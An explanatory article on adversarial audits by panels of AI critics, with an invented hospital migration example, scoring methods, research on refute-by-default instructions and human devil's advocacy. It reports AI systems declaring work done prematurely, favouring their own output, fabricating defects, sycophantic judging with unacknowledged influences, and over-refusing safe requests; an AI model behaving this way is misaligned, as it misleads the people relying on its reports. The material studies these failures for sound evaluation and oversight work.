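# Adversarial Audit by a Panel of AI Critics Told to Refute: Methods and Failure Modes

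## How an adversarial audit works

An adversarial audit is a review in which the reviewers are told to prove a piece of work wrong. In the AI version, several AI agents attack the work separately before anyone acts on it. Their objections are then checked, because an agent told to find faults will sometimes report faults that do not exist. The person in charge receives the defects that survived the check and the doubts that nobody could settle.

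An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) with access to tools. Anthropic says its agent Claude Code can read files, run commands and work through a problem on its own, unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits. A critic is an agent told to find what is wrong with a piece of work. A panel is several critics of the same work, together with the rule that combines their verdicts. A finding is a specific claim that the work has a defect.

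*Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You* (2026) argues for telling critics to refute a text because a model asked for a review tends to accept the text's premises. The essay's writer had searched a large archive for certain terms in the places they seemed likely to appear, found none, and stated in some software documentation that they appeared nowhere in the archive. One of four critics looked for counterexamples and found them within minutes. The example illustrates the purpose of the instruction, which is to get critics to test a claim instead of accepting it, but it is one practitioner's account of one sentence, and no ordinary review was run for comparison.

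### The hospital example

Take an invented hospital that wants to move its appointment records to a new computer system over a weekend.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Friday, 20:00 | Staff back up the appointment records |
| After the backup | Staff copy the backup to the new system |
| Sunday, 18:00 | The clinics switch to the new system |
| Sunday, 20:00 | Staff erase the old system |

This plan has two real defects. The clinics keep taking bookings in the old system until Sunday at 18:00, so anything patients book in the 46 hours after the backup never reaches the new system. Staff also erase the old system two hours after the switch, on Sunday evening, when hardly anyone has used the new one. If the new system fails on Monday morning, the hospital can't return to the old one. The early erasure also makes the first defect worse, because anyone who notices the missing bookings can recover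 them from the old system only until 20:00 on Sunday.

Suppose the critics report both defects and two other findings. "There is no backup" is a fabricated defect, since the backup is the first line of the plan. "The copy may not finish in time" stays unresolved, because nobody has measured the network to find out whether forty-six hours is enough.

### The steps, in order

**Freezing the plan.** Someone first fixes the version that the critics will attack, because if the planner keeps editing, the findings will describe a text that no longer exists. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), a field report on hunting software defects with AI agents, similarly starts from the latest stable release because maintainers routinely reject findings against unreleased code. The freeze should also cover the plan's goals. *The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* (2026), an invented story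 about a software migration, recommends writing down the scope, the meaning of "done" and the evidence that completion requires before any agent starts work. For the hospital, this record might include the line "no booking may disappear". Without it, the planner could tell the critics that losing a weekend of bookings was acceptable, and nobody could show otherwise.

**Briefing the critics.** Each critic receives the frozen plan, an instruction to refute it, and a lens, meaning the kind of error to look for. At the hospital, one critic might look for data loss, another for problems with recovery after a failure, and a third for timing problems. Separate lenses are meant to prevent duplication. *Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You* explains, "Five identical skeptics find the same bug five times." The essay's sample brief asks for a concrete demonstration, such as a counterexample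 or a piece of missing evidence, and tells a critic with no credible attack to report that the work survived its lens. BMad Method's *Adversarial Review*, part of a published set of workflows for AI-assisted development, is stricter: a reviewer who finds nothing must halt, then either analyse the work again or explain the empty result. The same page warns users to expect invented problems, which this rule could encourage.

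The critics also work in a fresh context, a session that contains the plan but none of the conversation that produced it. In Claude Code, subagents, which are agents that another agent launches for one task, normally work this way. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, each one starts without the history of the main conversation. Teaching slides from UT Austin explain that a model that has just built something still has its earlier choices in its context, and agreeing with them is the easiest way to continue. If the hospital's planner remarked early on that "nobody books at weekends", a critic that reads the remark may accept it and overlook the lost bookings.

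**Collecting the findings.** A usable finding names the step that fails, the resulting harm and the evidence. A verifier can trace "A patient who books on Saturday at 10:00 will be missing from the new system on Monday" through the plan, but has nothing to check in "The timeline is risky". Someone then merges the duplicates and sorts the remaining findings. *The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* separates findings that block the current change from those that would only improve the system for next time. Only the first kind should delay the change, because a critic without limits keeps producing findings.

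**Verifying the findings.** A verifier is an agent, a person or a test that decides whether a finding is true. *Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You* tells the verifier to try to refute the claimed defect, and to settle the question by reproducing it or showing that it cannot occur. A finding that the verifier cannot decide is dropped, whereas an attack that a critic cannot resolve counts against the plan. In the hospital example, the verifier rejects "There is no backup" by quoting the line for Friday at 20:00, and confirms the lost bookings by following the Saturday patient. It cannot confirm or reject the finding about copying time without the size of the records and the speed of the network, which it cannot learn by reading.

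Verification can remove most of what critics produce. The same essay describes a run in which verification cut 29 candidate defects to five real ones, and Agarwal reports that reviewers rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Both figures come mainly from software, where a verifier can often test a claim by running the code. The hospital can't test claims about its weekend by repeating it. A high rejection rate also doesn't prove that the rejections were right. Agarwal's reviewers unanimously rejected one candidate that later became a publicly registered vulnerability.

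**Combining the verdicts.** The panel needs a rule for combining separate reports into one result. If three critics with three lenses vote on the hospital plan, perhaps only the one assigned to the way back will mention the early erasure. A majority vote would then reject a true finding two to one. A rule that sends the plan back for any verified serious defect would keep it. The rule must also cover claims that nobody managed to check. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that in the research command that comes with Claude Code, agents vote on each claim, and the final report lists claims the verifiers could not check as unverified instead of refuted.

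The audit's results go to whoever decides, in this case the hospital's director, who should see the two confirmed defects with their evidence, the rejected finding with the reason for its rejection, and the unresolved finding. For unresolved findings, *The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* calls for an owner and the evidence that would settle the matter, which here means a named technician and a trial copy before Friday. The director can then freeze bookings for the weekend or carry them over by hand, and keep the old system for another month. The critics were not asked whether the hospital should change systems at all.

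### Counting true and false findings

A false alarm is a finding that reports a defect where there is none. The claim that a backup was missing, when it was not, is a false alarm. It is also a fabricated defect, because the critic made up the basis for it. A missed defect is a real defect that no critic reported, or that a critic reported but a verifier wrongly rejected. Three scores summarise how well an audit avoided false alarms and missed defects.

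Precision is the share of reported findings that are true. Recall is the share of real defects that the audit reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If we ignore the copying time, the hospital plan has exactly two real defects, and the scores depend on what reaches the director.

| Findings that reach the director | Precision | Recall | F1 |
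|---|---|---|---|
| Lost bookings, early erasure, no backup | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Lost bookings, early erasure | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lost bookings only | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.67 |

The top row is the critics' list before verification. A good verifier removes the false alarm, which produces the middle row. An overly strict verifier also removes the erasure finding. Every remaining finding is then true, but F1 is lower than with no verifier. This happens because F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. An ordinary average of 1.00 and 0.50 would be 0.75.

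Putting the copying time back on the critics' list and counting it as a false alarm lowers precision to 2/4. If a trial copy shows that the network is too slow, the plan had three real defects all along and precision is 3/4. Someone has to choose how to score such findings before comparing two audits. Otherwise, the choice may determine which audit scores better.

F1 also gives false alarms and missed defects equal weight, even though a missed defect can be much worse for a hospital. Someone with the plan in hand can dismiss the false alarm about the backup in a minute, but missing the early erasure could leave the hospital with no way to go back. Researchers still use F1 because it gives one number per method. For example, *Adversarial Review*, a protocol in which one agent reviews code and a critic audits the review, reports its results on one code-review benchmark as F1. A more basic problem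 is that recall requires a complete list of the real defects, which exists for the hospital only because the example is invented.

### Where the practice came from

People appointed human devil's advocates and red teams long before language models existed. The AI version grew out of research on a different problem, how humans can supervise models whose work they struggle to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two agents argue over a question or a proposed action in front of a human judge. In their example, one agent recommends a holiday in Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. In an audit, the objection would be a finding and the reply its refutation. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which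 Irving and his colleagues treated as an open empirical question. Their one experiment had agents argue about images of handwritten digits, not plans, before a simple classifier.

The next critics wrote out their objections. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries, including the models' own, and found that people given these critiques spotted about 50% more flaws. The researchers separated three tasks, as audits still do: judging whether an answer has any flaw, naming the flaw, and judging whether the criticism is valid. For the second task, the model had to produce a critique even of a perfect answer, and the researchers relied on the other two judgements to catch such critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) then described critics trained to review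 computer code, which caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some.

Researchers have since applied self-critique to plans, at least formal ones. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) prompts a model to go through its own plan and, for each action, look up the preconditions, check that they hold and write down the resulting state. This works on puzzles whose rules list every precondition. At the hospital, nobody has written down that erasing the old system requires a complete copy of its records elsewhere, so most of the critic's job is to supply that missing condition.

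### Present use, and when one critic is enough

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2 June 2026) describes how Claude Code now organises such work. In what the company calls a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a short program to launch and coordinate many subagents for the task at hand. One pattern is adversarial verification, in which each agent that does a piece of work is paired with a separate agent that looks for faults in its output, using a list of criteria. One example prompt asks for different agents to tear apart a business plan from the viewpoints of an investor, a customer and a competitor. Anthropic offers this prompt only as a suggestion and does not report how many objections from such a panel turned out to be true.

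Separate agents are meant to avoid three faults that Anthropic observes when Claude works for a long time in one session. Claude may stop early and declare the job done, for instance after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own results when asked to judge them. It also gradually loses track of the original goal, especially after the software has condensed the conversation to save space. Each separate agent starts fresh with one narrow task, but the agents share a model and may share its blind spots.

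Tuggle and Chan (2026), in *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, give a small example of auditing a document. They wrote a fictional letter to investors containing ten claims. Four contradict the accompanying records, and two are not covered by any record. One agent extracts the claims, ten verifiers check one claim each, and sceptics then try to refute every claim that a verifier has confirmed. The run took two and a half minutes and cost $3.29. Tuggle and Chan warn that the sceptics may be stricter than the answer key, for example by disputing whether a six-hour outage was "brief". Auditing the letter is easier than auditing the hospital's weekend, because the letter can be compared with records, while most of the facts relevant to the weekend lie in the future.

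The price rises with the size of the job. Anthropic's automated code review, which also sends out several agents and then verifies their findings, costs an average of $15 to $25 per review, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Anthropic therefore tells users to ask whether a task really needs more computing, and adds that most traditional coding tasks do not need five reviewers. Tuggle and Chan think a single agent can handle most tasks. They would use a workflow when the material is too large for one session, when verification is essential, or when the process will recur. Anthropic suggests that users who are still unsure run a trial on a small slice of the work first.

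The hospital plan qualifies for a panel because the step at 20:00 on Sunday erases the only complete set of the hospital's appointments. *Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You* reserves panels for work where a mistake is expensive or irreversible, and a panel here costs only a few dollars of computing. The plan's length alone would not justify one, since it has four steps and one careful critic might well find both defects.

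## What it means to refute by default

Refuting by default means deciding in advance that an unresolved doubt counts as a refutation. In the hospital audit, a critic following this rule would fail the plan because it was unclear whether the copy would finish in time. The rule governs the verdict and not the tone, so a critic can apply it politely, and harsh criticism that still lets the plan pass is not refuting by default.

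### Two opposite defaults

A rule to refute by default must specify whether an unresolved doubt refutes the plan or the finding. In *Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You*, the plan is refuted when a critic is unsure, and the finding is refuted when a verifier is unsure. According to the essay, the critic's default is meant to counter flattery, because ordinary reviewers tend to express uncertainty as hedged praise, and the verifier's default is meant to prevent paranoia. The essay describes a method without comparing this pair of defaults with any other, so it is not evidence that the pair works.

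In the hospital case, the two defaults conflict. The critic assigned to timing cannot learn the speed of the network, so it reports the plan as refuted. The verifier cannot learn the speed either, so it rejects the critic's finding. Because the verifier's default applies last, the plan passes with the network's speed still unknown. If only surviving findings go to the director, the director never hears about the problem.

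Even if the verifier's default keeps the copying time off the list of confirmed defects, the report should still present it to the director as an open question. It should list the measurements that would settle the question and explain that an overrun would leave the clinics without some of their appointments on Monday.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a strict verifier removes. The study examined notes that three commercial AI products had drafted from medical consultations. One model proposed possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each of them against the transcript, under an instruction to default to refuting when uncertain. For a sample of 1,295 possible errors, the researchers reran one of the two refuters with the same evidence and settings but a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected,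 even if it was minor or arguable. The model upheld 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The handling of uncertainty does not explain the whole gap, since the lenient instruction also told the model to keep minor errors.

Nearly all the findings that the full strict panel upheld were true. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But the same two clinicians also reviewed 13 findings that the panel had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The panel upheld 32.2% of findings about wrong doses or measurements, which can be checked against a transcript, but only 6.1% of findings about missing facts, which require a judgement about what belongs in a note. A verifier this strict would correctly reject the complaint that the hospital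 has no backup, because one line of the plan settles the question. But it might well also reject the complaint that two hours is too short a time to keep the old system, which is one of the plan's two real defects but a matter of judgement.

### How it differs from similar practices

If nobody has measured the network, a critic who refutes by default withholds approval until someone produces the measurement, whereas a neutral reviewer might approve the plan and suggest that the team confirm the copying time.

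But that critic does not have to recommend rejection. The essay's default applies only once the critic has a credible attack whose outcome is still unresolved. This condition matters because the director learns nothing about a plan from a critic who would reject any plan.

In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge may weigh an unresolved doubt either way. A refutation panel instead follows a written rule for the doubts that remain. Nobody on the panel defends the plan as a whole. The verifier comes closest, but it contests one finding at a time.

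Refuting by default most closely resembles a statistical test. A tester begins with a null hypothesis, such as "this gene has no effect", and keeps it until the data make it implausible. The critic's null hypothesis is "the plan is flawed", and the verifier's is "there is no defect". A proper test also limits how often the tester will reject a true null hypothesis, but a panel of critics has no such limit.

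### POPPER: falsification with a limited error rate

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system of AI agents that does offer one. The system, POPPER, checks scientific hypotheses such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". It does this by attacking the opposite claim, that the gene plays no such role. One agent derives a consequence of that null hypothesis, for instance that the gene's activity should show no correlation with the activity of genes related to interleukin-2. Another agent tests the consequence on existing data and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER then turns each p-value into a factor called an e-value and multiplies the factors together:

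$$e = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

A small p-value gives a large factor, and a p-value near 1 gives a factor below 1. Setting κ to 1/2 reproduces the totals that Huang and colleagues print for ZAP70:

| Test | p-value | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
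| Variants that affect the gene's activity | none | 0.5 (implied) | 1.33 (implied) |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.78 |

The test of variants produced no p-value. The final total comes to 30.78 only if POPPER treated that failure as a p-value of 1 and halved the evidence. The inconclusive test therefore counted against the hypothesis, as it would with a critic that refutes by default.

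POPPER declares a hypothesis validated once the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 at the error rate α of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues accept. When the null hypothesis is true, each factor averages at most 1 whatever the earlier results were, so the product also averages at most 1. Because the product is never negative, it can reach 10 at most one time in ten. If it did so more often, those cases alone would push the average above 1. This limit holds even if the agents stop as soon as they have enough evidence, which Fisher's older method of combining p-values does not guarantee.

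The proof assumes that each tested consequence really follows from the null hypothesis, that the agents choose each test without seeing the data it will use, and that the decision to stop depends only on results already in hand. To see whether the limit held in practice, the researchers shuffled columns in their datasets so that no real relationship remained. POPPER wrongly validated 8% to 10% of the hypotheses on three benchmarks, compared with 17% to 31% for Fisher's method. It validated 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. Without the step that checks whether each test is relevant, the error rate on the two genetic benchmarks rose to 30% and 34%. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 78% on one of them.

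A panel that audits a plan doesn't have this guarantee. Its critics give their objections in words, and nobody knows how often a given objection would be raised against a sound plan. Without that figure, there is no way to calculate an error rate from a result like "three critics found nothing".

### When an open doubt should count

Someone who cannot limit the error rate can still ask which error would be more expensive. Let $p$ be the probability that the suspected defect is real. Treating a sound plan as flawed costs $C_{false}$, and treating a flawed plan as sound costs $C_{miss}$. If correct decisions cost nothing, then treating the plan as flawed has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{false}$, and letting it pass has an expected cost of $p\,C_{miss}$. The first amount is smaller when

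$$p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

If acting on an unfounded doubt and ignoring a sound one are equally harmful, the director should act when the doubt is more than 50% likely to be sound. If ignoring a sound doubt is 20 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the director should act even on a doubt that is very probably unfounded.

This is a good argument for the critic's default, but it also shows a weakness in that default. The formula takes into account how probable a doubt is, whereas the default treats all unresolved doubts alike. A 10% chance that the network is too slow is above the threshold, but a 1% chance that the new system's supplier goes bankrupt over the weekend is below it, even though no critic can rule it out. Every plan has doubts like this, so a panel that counted them all would refute every plan.

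The threshold also depends on what action follows from treating the plan as flawed. Suppose the losses are 1 unit for a trial copy on Thursday, 10 for calling off the weekend, and 20 for a failed migration. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8%, for the trial copy and 10/30, or 33%, for calling off the weekend. A 10% doubt about the network therefore justifies the trial copy but not the cancellation. The director cannot choose between the two from a verdict of "refuted" alone.

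### Readiness to complain and ability to discriminate

A critic can catch more defects by objecting more readily, or by getting better at telling flawed work from sound work. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates the two. It models a critic as someone who registers some amount of evidence of trouble in every plan and objects when the amount exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the usual definitions. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the evidence from flawed work and the evidence from sound work, in units of their spread. The criterion is the position of the threshold. If $H$ is the share of flawed items that the critic objects to, and $F$ the share of sound items, then

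$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The table below measures the criterion from the average for sound work.

| Critic | Sensitivity | Criterion | Flawed plans caught | Sound plans objected to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Objects more readily | 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| Discriminates better | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

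A critic can raise its detection rate from 69% to 84% either by objecting more readily or by discriminating better. The critic that objects more readily also objects to half of all sound plans, while the one that discriminates better objects to about one in six. Both would score the same in an experiment that contains only flawed plans. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes the related point that two models with equal discrimination can have very different criteria and need different remedies.

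Most researchers measure the criterion from the midpoint between flawed and sound work and call it $c$. Moving the criterion from 0.5 to 0, as in the table, moves $c$ from 0 to $-0.5$, and a lower $c$ means the critic objects more readily.

### Do neutral reviewers approve too readily?

The usual argument for refuting by default starts from the claim that ordinary AI reviewers are too agreeable. Jain and colleagues have documented agreeableness in AI judges, and a favourable remark in the prompt can produce it. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), two models looked for "code smells", signs of poor design in a program. Telling the models that the code had already passed an automated analysis reduced both models' recall for one kind of smell to zero. Biased wordings like this one flipped between 40% and 72% of the decisions.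 In *Context Over Content* (2026), one added sentence about the consequences of the verdict made AI judges more lenient towards identical answers, and their written reasoning never mentioned the added sentence.

Both experiments show the effects of loaded instructions. They are a reason to keep praise and talk of consequences out of a critic's brief, but they don't show that a neutral brief makes critics lenient.

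Some models are much too strict under a neutral brief. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three openly available models whether worked solutions to math problems were correct. The models flagged 90% to 97% of the flawed solutions, but they also reported errors in 19%, 23% and 69% of the solutions that people had verified as correct. The researchers read 50 false alarms from the worst model and found 41 simply wrong. Many of the false alarms may come from the setup, since the models had to answer without reasoning first. When two of them could reason, their false-alarm rates dropped to about 6%.

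In code review, too, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often reject correct programs when they must also explain the verdict and propose a fix. The result was milder for scientific papers: *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that, for most AI reviewers, fewer than 10% of the objections raised against papers without planted errors were clearly false. So whether the premise holds depends on the model and the material. Telling a model to refute is meant to correct leniency, which isn't the problem when the model already objects to sound work.

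### Does a hostile instruction change where critics look?

If hostility only lowers a critic's threshold for mentioning doubts, the hospital could get the same effect by telling a neutral critic to mention more of them. The essay also claims that a critic told to refute will construct attacks that a reviewer would never attempt.

The ideal experiment would present the same sound and flawed plans under neutral, favourable and hostile instructions. The closest is a preliminary test by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, who gave models the same correct solutions with a plain restatement of the task, a strong push towards leniency or a strong push towards strictness. On one model, the push towards strictness raised false alarms by 12 percentage points, but the plain restatement alone raised them by almost 7. The push towards leniency lowered false alarms by 14 points on another model and by 4 on a third.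 Two other models did not respond to any of the three. Because every solution was correct, the test could not show whether the push towards strictness would also have helped models catch more real errors.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models on both dangerous and safe requests, though the task was to refuse the dangerous ones, not to audit plans. They gave the models vague instructions, explicit ones, and explicit ones with a default for uncertain cases, such as refusing when unsure. The average criterion was 0.506 with vague instructions and 0.363 with the default, which means the models refused more readily. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell dangerous requests from safe ones, hardly changed, going from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference well within chance. For a single model with those average values,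 refusals of dangerous requests would rise from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of safe ones from about 5% to 6%. Three of the 13 were leading commercial models, each tested on only 28 to 30 requests.

Other manipulations have much the same effect. In the main experiment by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, placing a finished audit and repair of a different solution earlier in the conversation made models less ready to object in all 15 combinations of model and wording. No gain in sensitivity remained significant after statistical correction, although the design could have missed a small one. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports on models that judged whether texts came from an AI. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, while sensitivity shifted reliably in three of them.

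The strict and lenient runs by Fox and colleagues also fit this pattern. From the strict run to the lenient one, 902 verdicts changed from refuted to upheld, and none changed the other way. If the strict instruction had led the model to different evidence, we would expect at least a few changes in the opposite direction.

Telling a critic what to look for has a clearer effect on what it finds. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compares three instructions for an AI judge that labels errors in chains of reasoning. With a generic instruction, the judge found 31% of the cases where a necessary premise was missing. With a list of error types, it found 79% without raising more false alarms. A further instruction to hunt for missing premises increased detection to 90%, but it also increased false alarms on sound reasoning from 20% to 50% and made the judge worse at spotting contradictions and invented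 facts. Most of the gain came from listing the error types, which did not require telling the judge to be hostile. This favours having each of the hospital's critics look for different kinds of defect, as long as the instructions are not so narrow that a critic sees its assigned defect everywhere.

A different list of objections doesn't prove that a critic looked in different places. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026), researchers gave AI reviewers a score to guide them, and the reviewers that moved towards it usually changed their emphasis on strengths or weaknesses to match. A hostile critic may likewise settle on the verdict first and then write the reasons.

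The essay's claim could still hold for critics with tools, because an instruction can change the outcome more when the critic decides what evidence to collect. The critic that disproved the essay writer's statement about an archive did so by searching the archive. The models in these experiments judged only the material they were given, so the experiments don't test this possibility.

### Are false alarms cheap?

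The remaining premise is that missing a defect is worse than having to remove a false alarm. This is plainly true for a single finding at the hospital. Across many audits, whether it holds depends on how many false alarms the critics raise for each extra defect they catch.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off between missing flawed work and rejecting sound work. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Each flawed recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the evidence needed to catch the error was always on the page. Adding a long account of how the assistant had supposedly verified a recommendation made the models more likely to reject it. The share of flawed recommendations they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of sound ones they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Their ability to tell flawed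 recommendations from sound ones stayed roughly the same. The increase in rejections came mainly from three openly available models, and the two Claude models barely changed.

Chen and colleagues then calculated the effect on 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. The extra suspicion prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. It would be worthwhile at the 20 to 1 ratio used earlier. But if only one recommendation in ten is flawed, the same rates prevent about 1.4 misses and add 189 false alarms, and the break-even ratio rises to about 135 to 1. An organisation that mostly produces sound plans therefore needs a much stronger reason to make its critics suspicious.

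Some of these models refuted by default without being told to. Once every piece of evidence carried a label naming the restaurant it described, about half of the remaining false alarms came from models that treated "not proven" as "wrong". The critics' stated confidence would not have helped a verifier sort the findings. The model with the most false alarms reported an average confidence of 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it correctly accepted one.

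Verification reduces false alarms, but it can also discard real defects, such as the 13 findings that the clinicians judged genuine and the vulnerability that Agarwal's reviewers unanimously rejected. Fox and colleagues started with 13,678 candidate errors and had little choice but to filter them by machine. The hospital's director has only four findings to consider before an irreversible step on Sunday evening, and can read all of them, including those the verifier rejected.

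## What research on human devil's advocates and red teams found

Most experiments with AI critics end with the critic's verdict. Researchers who study human groups have also examined what people do after hearing an objection, which is the hospital director's role in the audit.

### Five ways to organise opposition

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe. The Catholic Church created the office in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In management experiments on devil's advocacy, half of a group typically writes a plan, the other half criticises it, and the first half revises it. In dialectical inquiry, the second half must also build a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and the two halves then debate which assumptions to keep.

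In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and explains what went wrong. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts this with an ordinary critique, in which the team considers what might go wrong. To begin a premortem, the leader announces that the project has failed badly, and everyone writes down possible reasons alone. The members then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

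A murder board is a committee of experts that bluntly questions a plan's authors and tries to find technical grounds for rejecting the plan. The practice comes from the American military, and politicians use it to rehearse for hearings. A red team acts as an opponent would, for instance by breaking into its own organisation's network. Red stood for the Soviet Union in American Cold War simulations. Some organisations now use the name for any group told to think through unlikely alternatives.

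| Form | What it might look like at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | A manager who likes the plan argues against switching on Sunday |
| Dialectical inquiry | A second team assumes that the new system will fail at first, and proposes running both systems for a month |
| Premortem | The director announces that it is Monday, the migration has failed, and everyone must write down why |
| Murder board | Database engineers and clinic managers question the planner about every step |
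| Red team | Security staff try to steal the records while they are being copied |

An AI panel told to refute has the same aim as a murder board, but its members, like a devil's advocate, object because they were told to. It is a red team only if the critics imitate an opponent. That would be the wrong instruction for the hospital, because the lost bookings and the early erasure can both happen without an attacker.

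### Do assigned critics improve decisions?

The best-known comparison is *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986). Groups of business students analysed a company's situation and recommended a strategy. Some used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and the rest talked until they reached a consensus. Both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more willing to keep working together. These differences matter in organisations such as hospitals, where staff must carry out the plan once the debate is over.

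Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, asked whether groups did better than their own members. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced recommendations and assumptions that were significantly better than the average of their members' individual work, but groups using consensus did not.

It is less clear which of the two conflict methods works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. This time the groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

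Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, that people made better judgements when they had faced a devil's advocate. Studies in this literature usually compared the devil's advocate with an "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive only the analysis and proposals of staff specialists. The finding therefore supports adding a critique to a recommendation, but it doesn't establish that a devil's advocate works better than a careful neutral reviewer, which is the comparison needed to judge an instruction to refute.

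In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants worked on a company case and received the devil's advocate's critique in writing or on videotape rather than in person. Both formats resemble what the hospital's director gets from an AI panel more closely than a live argument would.

In all these studies, researchers judged the quality of recommendations or assumptions on paper. No company carried out the strategies, so nobody learned whether the better-rated ones would have made more money. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry also give a discussion more structure, which might explain some of the benefit that researchers credit to dissent.

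### Assigned against sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that people respond differently to opposition when they know the dissenter was asked to disagree. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The researchers had written all the messages in advance. Each participant saw two others agree with her preference for a low sum. The last member either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

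Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position. If a planner reacts to AI critics as the devil's advocate group did, an audit could leave the planner more attached to a flawed plan.

The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a more believable advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed dissenting comments from a script. In the three devil's advocate conditions, the group knew that the advocate held the assigned view, knew that she held the opposite view, or did not know what she believed. In a fourth condition, she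 dissented without being asked. Afterwards, participants wrote down as many solutions as they could.

Only the unprompted dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. It made no difference whether the devil's advocate believed her own case. This is surprising because an advocate who believed her case was as sincere as the unprompted dissenter and used the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to dissent. Nemeth suggests that role-playing shows no courage or conviction, and that listeners treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade someone who is playing a part.

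"Sincerity" is a slightly misleading name for what the experiment varied, because what mattered was whether the listeners knew that the dissent had been ordered. The experiment counted and rated ideas but had no correct decision to check them against, and someone with more ideas for solving the hospital's problem may still choose a bad one.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied the tendency of groups to seek information that supports the option they already prefer. They put 201 employees and managers in groups of three, varying whether the members really disagreed and whether the group used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement prevented one-sided searching more effectively than the devil's advocate did. Confidence explained part of the effect.

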